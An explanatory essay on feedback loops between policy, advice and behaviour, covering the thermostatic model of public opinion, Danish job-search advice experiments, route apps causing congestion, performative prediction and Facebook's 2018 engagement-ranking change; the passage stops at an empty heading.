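Romanian couples could resist Decree 770 only in private, but citizens of a democracy can also tell pollsters that a policy has gone too far and vote against the government responsible. Americans react to policy so regularly that political scientists compare them to a thermostat. When government spending on something rises, fewer people say the government should spend more on it, and when spending falls, more people do. Researchers have measured this balancing feedback unusually well because a large national survey has asked Americans the same questions about spending since 1973 and the federal government sets a budget every year.

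### The gap between what people want and what they have

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out the model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He distinguished the level of policy the public would like, *P\**, from the level in force, *P*. Pollsters rarely try to measure *P\**, since few people have a figure for the defence budget in mind. They ask instead whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. The answers reflect the public's relative preference, *R*, which is the gap between the two levels:

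$$R = P^* - P$$

If *P\** stays the same, *R* falls whenever *P* rises. Wlezien's *P* is actual policy, but people can only react to policy they have heard about, so in practice *P* is policy as they perceive it.

Suppose that five residents of a town would like it to spend 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 million dollars a year on buses. The resident in the middle wants 50 million, which serves as *P\**. The council then raises the budget twice:

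| Bus budget ($ million) | *R* | Residents who want more | Residents who want less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +5 | 3 | 2 |
| 55 | −5 | 2 | 3 |
| 65 | −15 | 1 | 4 |

Support for more bus spending drops from 60% to 20%, though nobody has changed their mind about how much the town should spend. Residents who want a budget of 20 million or 80 million give the same answer every time. The drop comes entirely from people in between whose preferred amount the budget has passed. The local newspaper might still report that the town has turned against buses.

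### What happened when Congress changed the budget

Wlezien tested the model on American polls and budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage of people who said the government was spending too little minus the percentage who said it was spending too much. After adjusting for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, he found that each 1% rise in inflation-adjusted defence appropriations went with a 2.7-point fall in net support for more defence spending. Most of the reaction had already appeared in December polls, soon after Congress made its decisions. Politicians also respond to voters, but that would make spending and demand for it rise together, so it cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions.

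Public opinion reacted much less to spending on social programmes. A 1% rise in total appropriations for cities, education, the environment, health and welfare lowered net support by only 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defence. Except for welfare, people did not reliably react to the budget of the particular programme they were asked about. Wlezien's explanation is that many people had heard that President Reagan was cutting "social programs", but few knew what had happened to the education budget.

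His results also show that *P\** moves. People wanted more defence when they disliked the Soviet Union more, and more social spending when they were optimistic about the economy. Even with those influences held constant, the defence budget had to grow by about 4% a year in real terms to keep net support from rising.

Fifteen years of data is not much for conclusions this precise. But Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, found a similar pattern in social spending from 1976 to 2019. Demand for more spending fell as total social spending rose, and grew as the country got richer. Education was an exception this time, as demand did not respond reliably to spending.

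### What people notice, and whom they hold responsible

People have to learn that policy has changed before they can react to it. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good indication of where policy is heading, and that the public responds, including people who follow politics less closely. The response is weaker where people hear less. Wlezien's original study found no reliable reaction to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

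In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) think most people rely on much less information. They know which party holds the White House, and assume that policy moves left under Democrats and right under Republicans. The health-care law that President Obama signed in 2010 relied on private insurers, and its requirement to buy insurance came from a conservative research institute. Americans still saw it as a decisively liberal law, because a Democrat proposed it and Democrats passed it.

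To test this, Coggins and colleagues measured how far opinion moved each year towards or away from the president's party. On 20 of 21 issues that consistently divide the parties, such as taxes and health care, it moved away on average, although only about half of these results were statistically significant. The drift is slow. On the economy, where it was among the clearest, opinion moved 0.8 points a year, or about six over a two-term presidency. On ten issues that divide the parties less, including Social Security, crime and public lands, they found no significant movement away from the president's party. They sorted the issues by judgement, so hindsight may have influenced the grouping, but the contrast between the two groups is large.

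Opinion on equal rights for Black people, women and gay people instead grew more liberal over decades, under presidents of both parties. In Wlezien's terms, *P\** itself had moved. Coggins and colleagues attribute this to social movements, major events and younger generations replacing older ones.

Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested whether people react only to the president's party label, in which case accounting for party should remove the estimated effect of actual spending. Net support for social spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents, but accounting for party reduced the estimated effect of spending by only 13%, so people seem to react to both. The reaction to the label can be mistaken, since demand for cuts might still grow under a Democratic president who cut spending.

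Evidence from other countries is thinner. When Wlezien and Soroka began comparing countries in the early 2000s, almost all research on opinion and policy was about the United States. By 2010 they had found the thermostatic response in Britain and Canada too, though its strength varied between countries. People probably find it harder to assign responsibility where national and provincial governments share the cost of a service, because a patient who sees a shorter queue may not know which government to credit.

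Even when the public notices policy and knows who made it, its opinion changes policy only if the government responds. Wlezien found signs that the government does so only in part. American opinion grew more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. If politicians had followed it closely, the gap between *P\** and *P* would have closed quickly and such long swings would not have occurred. The pressure on politicians also depends on how much each side cares. According to Good Authority's *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration*, opponents of immigration care more about the issue than supporters do, so a shift in favour of immigration puts less pressure on politicians than an equal shift against it.

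### Immigration from 2024 to 2026

The polling firm Gallup has asked Americans since 1965 whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased". The table shows summer readings from this series (Gallup, 2026). Net support is the percentage wanting an increase minus the percentage wanting a decrease.

| Year | President | Increase (%) | Decrease (%) | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
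| 2009 | Obama | 14 | 50 | −36 |
| 2016 | Obama | 21 | 38 | −17 |
| 2020 | Trump | 34 | 28 | +6 |
| 2022 | Biden | 27 | 38 | −11 |
| 2024 | Biden | 16 | 55 | −39 |
| 2025 | Trump | 26 | 30 | −4 |
| 2026 | Trump | 31 | 29 | +2 |

In June 2024, when Joe Biden was president and after a surge in illegal border crossings, 55% of Americans wanted less immigration. A year later, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, the figure had fallen to 30%. By then his administration was carrying out deportations and had suspended refugee programmes. In June 2026 the figure was 29%, a change well within the poll's four-point margin of error.

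This is what the model predicts if *P\** is fairly stable and people saw policy become much stricter. The party breakdown in Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) also fits. The share wanting less immigration fell by 40 points among Republicans, to 48%, by 21 among independents and by 12 among Democrats. People in both parties could see that immigration was falling, and some in each no longer wanted it lower. Democrats are unlikely to have changed their minds by following Trump's lead.

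Respondents may have been reacting to conditions at the border more than to policy. Axios' *Americans warm to immigration as Trump ramps up deportations* (2025) reports that unauthorized crossings reached their lowest level in decades early that year, after several months of decline. If crossings had fallen for a reason other than policy, many people would probably have given the same answers. The balancing loop would still exist, but it would respond to the number of arrivals, and a government could get credit or blame for changes it had not caused.

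Party loyalty may have added to the shift. Gallup's report on its 2026 poll, *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, suggests that some Republicans relaxed because their party was now dealing with the problem. It also mentions changes in political messaging.

Others may have disliked the way the government enforced the law. In PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), 35% viewed Trump's handling of immigration favourably, down from 48% in March 2025. *How 2026's divisive immigration politics could lead to a solution* (Dionne, 2026) links the decline partly to the deaths of US citizens during enforcement in Minneapolis. Those deaths came after the 25-point drop in Gallup's series, so they cannot explain it, and Ipsos' *Where Americans stand on immigration* (2026) also finds that attitudes had been softening for some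 time. One national series cannot separate the effects of policy, border conditions and party loyalty, because all three changed within a few months.

Net support for immigration rose by 19 points between 2009 and 2016, while Obama, a Democrat, was president, which is evidence against the idea that opinion always moves against the president's party. A change in *P\** may partly explain the rise, since Tesler and Griffin found in *Pushed and Pulled* that Democrats and independents became notably more liberal on immigration between 2011 and 2020. Good Authority says that immigration politics has "become" thermostatic, which would make sense if the reaction depends on the parties taking clear and opposite positions, as Coggins and colleagues argue.

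### Whether the question produces the pattern

Asking people whether they want "more or less" spending guarantees part of this pattern. A resident who wants 50 million dollars spent on buses will, if he answers accurately, say "more" when the budget is 45 million and "less" when it is 55 million. An apparent backlash may therefore come from people who want the same level of spending as before and have noticed that the budget has reached or passed it.

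Coggins and colleagues examined whether the question wording could explain the whole pattern. Pollsters also use this wording for aid to cities, public lands and space, where opinion shows no thermostatic movement, and for many questions about equality, where opinion rose steadily anyway. The wording alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern, and people also need to believe that policy has changed. These comparisons don't establish how much of the pattern would remain if pollsters instead asked people what level they wanted.

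Another Gallup question, on whether immigration is good or bad for the country, provides a partial check because it doesn't mention the present level. The share answering "good" fell from 77% in 2020 to 64% in 2024, then rose to 79% in 2025. The swing is smaller than on the question about levels, but comparison with the present level would not explain it. People's view of immigration itself seems to have shifted against the party in power. In 2026, however, the share fell to 73% with Trump still in office, mostly because of a decline among Republicans, which the thermostat model does not readily explain.

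### Lasting and temporary changes in opinion

Someone who wants to steer opinion can change *R* in several ways, some with longer-lasting results than others. Suppose the public wants a budget of 50 and has one of 50, so *R* is zero. A government cuts the budget to 40, *R* rises to +10, and the opposition wins an election by promising to restore the money. Once the money is restored, *R* returns to zero and the demand that helped the opposition win is gone. Politicians who mistake such a surge for a lasting change in what the public wants are likely to go too far, and then opinion turns against them.

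Now suppose the budget stays at 50 while a campaign persuades people to want 60. *R* again rises to +10, then returns to zero when the government raises the budget to 60. The polls look as they did before the campaign, but this time the budget is 10 higher, and the public has no reason to push it back down.

A campaign can get the same increase without changing what people want, by convincing them that the budget is 10 lower than it is. They demand more, the government raises spending to 60, and people who think it is 50 are satisfied. They now have more spending than they want, and will object only if they discover the true figure. Balancing feedback protects people from unwanted policy only when they perceive the policy accurately, and it cannot correct their misperceptions.

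AI could be used for either kind of campaign. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who reshape mass preferences as AI makes persuasion cheaper, which corresponds to moving *P\**. A chatbot that tells millions of people what their government is doing can also change perceived policy, even if it never tries to persuade them. If people in an experiment ask for "more" or "less" after talking to a chatbot, researchers therefore also need to ask what they believe current policy is, to tell whether the chatbot changed their aims or their beliefs about current policy.

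## Job-search advice and route guidance given to many people at once

A vacancy usually goes to one person and a road holds only so many cars, so job seekers and drivers feel the effects of one another's reactions much sooner than voters, who may wait years for an election to object to government spending. Advice to job seekers or drivers can start out good and become bad because people follow it. Economists in Denmark measured this among job seekers by advising a minority of them in some places and nearly all of them in others.

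### Drawing lots among places, then among people

People in Denmark on unemployment benefits must log in to the public employment service's website at least once a week. In March 2019 the website gained a new dashboard for the 92,098 people then on benefits. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, randomly varied what it showed. One group saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations on their search profile. Another saw up to three alternative occupations, which the software picked from those that unemployed people in the same line of work had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

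The economists drew lots first among municipalities and then among individuals, whereas an ordinary trial would draw lots only among individuals. In 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities nobody received advice, in 44 about 60% of job seekers did, and in the other 44 about 90% did. The second draw decided who in those 88 municipalities would get it. Comparing advised and unadvised people in the same municipality gives the individual effect. Comparing municipalities shows how that effect changes with coverage, and whether unadvised people gain or lose when many of their competitors get help. Since people also look for work across municipal borders, the economists measured coverage over each person's own municipality and all those next to it, and it ranged from 10% to 91%.

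### How the gain disappeared

The average job seeker earned 146,214 kroner in the following year. The table shows the 2022 working paper's estimates of how much more or less advised people earned than unadvised people at the same level of coverage.

| Coverage | Suggested occupations | Vacancy counts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +12,746 | +12,374 | +11,415 |
| 50–75% | +1,213 | +2,985 | +63 |
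| Over 75% | −2,014 | −733 | −867 |

Where no more than half of job seekers got advice, those who saw either suggested occupations or vacancy counts worked about 9.5% more hours and earned about 8.5% more than the control group. Seeing both did not increase the gain. The advantage disappeared where more than 75% got advice. The negative differences in the bottom row are small enough that they could easily be chance, so they are not evidence of harm.

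The size of the gain at low coverage is uncertain. For suggested occupations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5,000 to 20,500 kroner, or 3% to 14% of average earnings. The decline at higher coverage is better established, since the advantage shrank by 14,760 kroner between the lowest and the highest coverage, five times the standard error. An ordinary trial, which ignores coverage, would have missed both the gain and the decline. When Altmann and colleagues pooled the whole country in this way, vacancy counts raised a year's earnings by 1.9%, and the other two kinds of advice had no reliable effect.

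The same estimates imply that advising more people can lower the total gain. Among 100 job seekers, advising 40 raises total earnings by about 490,000 kroner a year, while advising 90 raises them by about 190,000. These figures are averages over the three kinds of advice, with the earnings of unadvised people in low-coverage areas as the baseline. Their margin of error is wide, but they give no reason to think that advising the additional 50 people helped.

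### Job seekers who displace one another

Economists call it displacement when someone who gets help takes a job that another person would otherwise have had. Researchers have found that several traditional job-search programmes displaced people who got no help. In Denmark, the people who got advice displaced one another instead. Earnings among those who got no advice rose by about 0.5% for every ten percentage points of extra coverage, although that result could be chance (p = 0.08).

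The likely reason is that people with similar profiles received similar tips. To check, Altmann and colleagues counted applications per vacancy in the occupations to which each person applied. The estimates imply that, in the first month, people who received suggestions faced about half as much competition as the control group if hardly anyone around them had advice. This advantage shrank as coverage rose, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 64% coverage. The line for their earnings advantage, which comes from separate data, reaches zero at about 70%. Both figures are rough, and the pattern in applications weakens over the full year, perhaps because people left the crowded occupations. Still, competition explains the earnings results better than, say, weak advice, which would have helped little at low coverage too.

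Suggested occupations made up 26.5% of the control group's applications to employers and about 27.1% among people who saw the suggestions, a small difference that is hard to reconcile with a gain of 8.5%. Benefit recipients have to register roughly two applications a week and may not record the rest, so their search could have changed more than the register shows. The gain at low coverage may also have been smaller than estimated. The areas don't seem to have differed beforehand, since coverage in 2019 did not predict the earnings of people who had been on benefits there a year earlier.

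A public employment service could respond by advising only the people who benefit most. In low-coverage areas, suggested occupations mainly helped people whose own occupations had few vacancies. Long-term unemployed people gained at least as much as others. This fits a separate experiment in which Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026, *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*) found large positive effects on earnings and on the chance of a stable job. Such a programme would stay useful only while the people it advises are a minority of those competing for the same jobs.

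### Sharing out the recommendations

Another approach is to advise many people but send them to different places. Job sites don't necessarily do this. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes a system that ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker, and acknowledges that many people may therefore get the same one. In *ReCon*, Mashayekhi and Lijffijt (2023) instead trained a recommender both to match each person well and to spread vacancies evenly over everybody. It did well on both in two sets of job-market data, though a test on existing data can't show whether more people find work. Recommenders tuned for clicks or views can also make a labour market work worse, according to growing evidence cited in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), which describes a field experiment on a platform for one-off shifts.

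New York City has tried the approach on school places. Its eighth-graders rank their choices from more than 900 high-school programmes, and a central algorithm assigns each student to one. The city also tells applicants their chance of getting into each programme, with "high" meaning at least 99%. These estimates rely on other students applying much as they did before. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to recommend nearby high-performing programmes to students whose schools rarely send anyone to such programmes, without making the estimates wrong.

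They first simulated the previous year's admissions, assuming that a given share of students would put a recommended programme at the top of their list. They then lowered the number of recommendations for any programme where too many students with a "high" chance missed out. Finally, they shared out the permitted recommendations so that as many students as possible got at least one. The results below assume that one student in five follows a recommendation.

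| Method | Recommendations sent | Applicants accepted | Students placed in a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every suitable programme to every student | 26,325 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Capped and shared out | 16,175 | 89% | 1,744 |

The capped version made 39% fewer recommendations than the uncapped one, and 9% more students got a place. The lack of caps most hurt students who had only one suitable programme within reach, 52% of whom got in without caps, compared with 76% with them.

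For 2025–26 admissions, the school system emailed capped recommendations to the families of 444 students and compared these students with a control group of 822. In the emailed group, 16.4% ranked a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the control group ranked one that would have been recommended to them. The shares who got a place in such a programme were 5.6% and 3.3%, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.07). No recommended programme turned an emailed student away, but this is weak evidence that the caps prevented crowding, because the trial was too small to cause any. Only 25 emailed students depended on such a place, and 27 of the 28 control students in the same position also got in.

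Chiang and colleagues calculated that at most 873 of 4,982 suitable students could have taken a place at the 15 programmes in the trial without pushing out others who had a "high" chance. Helping more students would require more seats. The caps go out of date. When the researchers recalculated them with the next year's applications, four of the 15 programmes had become so popular that the right number of recommendations was zero.

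### Two roads and a late report

Navigation apps give advice about a scarce good, road space, to far more people than job-search services do, and much more often. Suppose that 1,000 drivers commute each morning by a northern or a southern road, and that with *n* cars on a road the trip takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes. If they split evenly, everyone needs 20 minutes. On Monday, 510 happen to go north and 490 south, so the trips take 20.2 and 19.8 minutes. On Tuesday an app reports these times, and all 1,000 drivers follow it south. They need 30 minutes, while the empty northern road would have taken 10. On Wednesday the app reports Tuesday's times, so they all go north and again need 30 minutes. They will keep switching every morning as long as they trust the app, even though each report is accurate about the day before.

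If only half the drivers follow the report and the rest split evenly, the busier road carries 750 cars and takes 25 minutes, and the average trip takes 22.5 minutes. Halving the share who follow the report therefore cuts the average delay by three-quarters, from 10 minutes to 2.5. In general, the delay grows with the square of that share, because more drivers make the mistake and each of them waits in a longer queue.

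In this example the app has no useful information to give, because the roads are equally good. If roadworks then add 10 minutes to the northern road and the app recommends the southern one all morning, drivers without the app still split evenly between the two.

| Share who follow the app | Northern road (min) | Southern road (min) | Average trip (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 25% | 27.5 | 22.5 | 24.4 |
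| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100% | 20 (empty) | 30 | 30 |

When only a few drivers use the app, they save time and reduce traffic on the northern road. At half coverage, the two roads take equally long, so users no longer save time compared with other drivers. At full coverage, the average trip is five minutes longer than with no app. The Danish results follow a similar pattern up to the middle of this table, but they don't clearly show the loss in the last row.

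Real drivers don't all switch to the faster road at once. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models drivers who are more likely to take a road the faster it seems, but who see outdated travel times. When the information was delayed only slightly, the swings in traffic between two roads died out. Beyond a critical delay, they grew until both roads jammed, even though the roads had room for all the traffic. The same happened in simulations of individual cars on a small street grid.

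On that grid, the best share of informed drivers depended on how old the information was. When it was nearly current, the streets handled the most traffic if every driver had it. When it was older, they handled the most if only some drivers had it and the others chose at random, because random choices dampened the overreaction. When it was very old, the streets could handle more traffic if every driver chose at random than if every driver was informed. The case for limiting coverage therefore depends on the delay, and apps that update within minutes may be current enough not to need a limit.

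Too many app users can also cause congestion without any swings. In the model in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023), traffic settles down, but in some cases, depending on the share of drivers who use the app, only part of it gets through and the rest queues at the start. All these results about model drivers show that accurate apps can create congestion, but how often and how badly this happens on real streets remains open. Krall and colleagues left the size of the effect in real street networks to later work.

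### What a navigation company could do

One remedy is to make drivers react less. Krall and colleagues tried averaging travel times over a longer period, so a brief jam would not send everyone elsewhere. This helped when the information was already old but did harm when it was fresh, because averaging makes it older. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (2020), Bianchin and Pasqualetti also found swings in their model and proposed regulating how fast travellers respond to congestion.

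A company could also split its recommendations. With two equally good roads, it would send 500 drivers along each. Everyone would need 20 minutes, and nobody could save time by ignoring the advice. During the roadworks, the company would have to choose between equal travel times and the lowest average. If it sends 250 drivers north and 750 south, both trips take 25 minutes and nobody has a reason to disobey. Sending 375 drivers north lowers the average to 24.4 minutes, the minimum possible, but those drivers need 27.5 minutes while the others need 22.5. Drivers who discover the difference may stop trusting the app. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) treats trust as part of the design problem. It works out which traffic information keeps flows stable in a model of parallel roads, and gives a numerical case in which such information shortens total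 travel time and remains credible.

To split drivers well between routes, the company has to forecast how they will respond to what it tells them. But publishing a forecast can make it wrong, which is an old problem in forecasting.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Two 1954 papers, Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that under fairly mild conditions a public forecast can be right even when the people it describes react to it. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if no poll were published or if a poll put her at 50%, but each point above 50 in a published poll costs her half a point as voters rally to the underdog. If a pollster announces 60%, she will get 55%, but if the pollster announces 56.7%, she will get 56.7%, as forecast.

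A graph can show the general argument, with the published forecast along the bottom and the actual result up the side, both from 0% to 100%. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, the curve has no gaps. It begins at or above 0% on the left and ends at or below 100% on the right, so it must somewhere meet the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal. A strong bandwagon effect can make it meet the diagonal several times. Any one of several forecasts would then come true if published, so the publisher could choose between outcomes and still be right.

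The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster who doesn't know how people react still has to find it. On the two equal roads, the forecast "20 minutes each" is correct if drivers then split evenly, but a company that just reports yesterday's times never reaches that forecast. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this search by asking what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on new data, with people reacting to each version.

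Their answer depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the population's data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes by one unit, and γ is the least the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a change in the data moves that lowest point, which is where retraining puts the model. One unit of change in the data can therefore move the retrained model by at most β/γ. Since each unit of change in the model moves the data by at most ε, every round multiplies the gap by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one, so the gaps keep shrinking and retraining converges on a model that no longer needs to change. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining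 can fail to converge above that limit.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the trip time on one road and each day replaces its forecast with the time it has just observed. A forecast of 20 minutes would prove correct. For every minute the forecast is above 20, 40 drivers avoid the road, which makes the trip 0.8 minutes faster, and forecasts below 20 attract drivers at the same rate. Starting from 25 minutes, the forecasts go to 16, 23.2 and 17.4, approaching 20. If 60 drivers react to each minute, ε rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the forecasts go to 14, 27.2 and 11.4, moving further from 20 each day. With the usual squared-error loss, γ and β are equal here, so the forecasts settle only if ε is below 1. Gain also rises with the number of users here, so the same software can work well in its first year and fail after it becomes popular.

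Chiang and colleagues classify predictions of New York students' admission chances as performative, because a recommendation based on a "high" chance can lower that chance. They simulated students' reactions before sending any emails, rather than retraining repeatedly until the predictions settled, which would have meant a year of disappointed students for each round. The simulation is only as accurate as its assumptions about who will follow the advice.

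When retraining settles on a model, that model is the best one for the data it produces. Another model might make people's behavior easier to predict, so Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that people are better off. During the roadworks, a forecast of 25 minutes for both roads can come true every morning, even though a different split of the same drivers would shorten the average trip.

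## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and how publishers adapted

When a social network changes how it ranks posts, publishers and politicians can respond by writing different posts, whereas drivers who follow a traffic report choose among existing roads. In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, the personalized list of posts that users see, and said the change would make their time there more valuable. Most of the evidence about what followed comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. She had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, so her collection probably contains more about problems than about successes.

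### The stated aim and the business reason

In 2018, Facebook announced that it would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that users felt public posts were "crowding out the personal moments", as quoted in DW's *Zuckerberg to overhaul Facebook news feed* (2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The new goal was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, said the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher.

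Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on the internal documents. For years, people had been posting less about their own lives, and the company feared that users might eventually leave. The two aims were compatible up to a point, since people may well abandon an app that is bad for them. But although Facebook could count interactions every day, it had to ask users to learn whether they were meaningful.

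### Thirty points for a comment

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from December 2017 that set the points for each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A photo of a new baby that gets 40 likes and two significant comments from close friends would score 40 + (2 × 30) = 100. A political article with significant comments from 20 strangers would score 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180, whether the comments are thanks or insults.

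Facebook's analysts had little more than a month to choose these weights. They based them partly on a survey that asked over 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful. People said that who interacted with them mattered more than how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The analysts also based the weights on experiments that estimated how many more posts people would write if they received more likes or comments.

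According to an internal document quoted by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio in *Ranking for engagement*, a user's like on a newspaper's post did not count towards the score because it was not an interaction between friends. A newspaper could add to the score only if a reader reshared its post and the reader's friends then reacted, commented or reshared it again. Facebook called the points expected from this chain "downstream MSI". To reach readers, publishers therefore had to write posts that people would share and discuss.

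### What publishers and parties did

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But not all divisive publishers prospered, and the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic over the same period.

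Facebook's researchers looked into the complaint. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. This correlation may not be due to the ranking, because an upsetting story could attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. The memo's author also predicted that some publishers would exploit the pattern for profit.

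Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers took these accounts seriously, but the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame someone else for the change.

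For The Washington Post (2021), the outside analyst Dominik Batorski examined the official Facebook pages of Poland's main parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. His evidence that parties changed in response is weaker. The opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Parties also campaign through unofficial pages, which Batorski did not count.

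The best-known detail from the documents is that an angry reaction counted for five likes, but this explains less than it seems to. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the weighting began in 2017, before the ranking change, and applied equally to "love". Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "love" about 11 billion times, so love contributed about 25 times as many points. Anger mattered more on some kinds of posts, since Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Comments may have mattered even more, because one comment, which could be an insult, counted as much as six emoji reactions.

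### What the company said and changed

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Another argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook was popular. Both were answering a larger claim than the one in the internal memos, that the ranking rewarded worse posts. Zuckerberg denied that Facebook deliberately promoted anger for profit, and pointed out that advertisers don't want to appear next to angry content.

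Meanwhile, Facebook had been changing the formula. It cut all emoji reactions to four points in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, and that autumn it reduced "angry" to zero. In spring 2020 it reduced the weight of downstream MSI for political and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant Facebook was judging the fix by the metric whose faults it was meant to correct.

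In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company had reduced political content much more than almost anyone outside the company knew. It reversed course in January 2025, a decision Hodás (2025) criticizes in *Zuckerberg’s U-turn unleashes torrent of unmediated political content*.

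### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. If a school's funding depends on test scores, for example, teachers may drill pupils for the test, so the scores become a worse measure of learning and the pupils also learn less. For Facebook, Goodhart's law would mean that comments became a worse sign of worthwhile conversation, and Campbell's warning would mean that journalism and politics got worse too.

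Suppose a feed shows ten posts a day, and each post is scored by how glad the reader is to have seen it. News from a friend gets four comments and scores 3, an article gets one comment and scores 1, and a quarrel gets eight comments and scores −2. Six items of friends' news, one quarrel and plenty of articles are available. The old ranking shows three items of friends' news and seven articles. The new ranking puts the posts with the most comments first.

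| | Friends' news | Articles | Quarrels | Comments | Value to reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 3 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| New ranking, same posts available | 6 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 19 |
| New ranking, after publishers adapt | 4 | 0 | 6 | 64 | 0 |

At first the new ranking raises both comments and value to the reader. Then publishers notice that quarrels rank highest, and they write five more. Comments nearly double again while value falls to zero, so a company that watches only comments will think things are going better than ever. But if six quarrels had been available from the beginning, the feed would have matched the last row immediately, without anybody adapting, and comments would have been a poor proxy for value from the start.

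A small trial can show that a measure is poor from the start, but it cannot show how publishers will adapt to it, because they do not rewrite their posts for a feed that only one reader in a hundred sees. Facebook told Metz that it had run three tests of the new scale before launch, but each covered only a subset of users.

Facebook's experience shows signs of both failures. The weights did not depend on what a comment said, and a reshare with added text earned 30 points although many users had told the company they cared little about reshares. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity stayed the same. Reordering existing posts could produce this improvement before any publisher changed its habits, which suggests that the weights were a poor proxy. The clearest sign of adaptation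 is that people pushed posts up the feed with comments consisting of a single full stop, each of which counted for as much as 15 likes until autumn 2020. Similarly, some website owners now write pages to influence chatbots' answers.

### What outside researchers found

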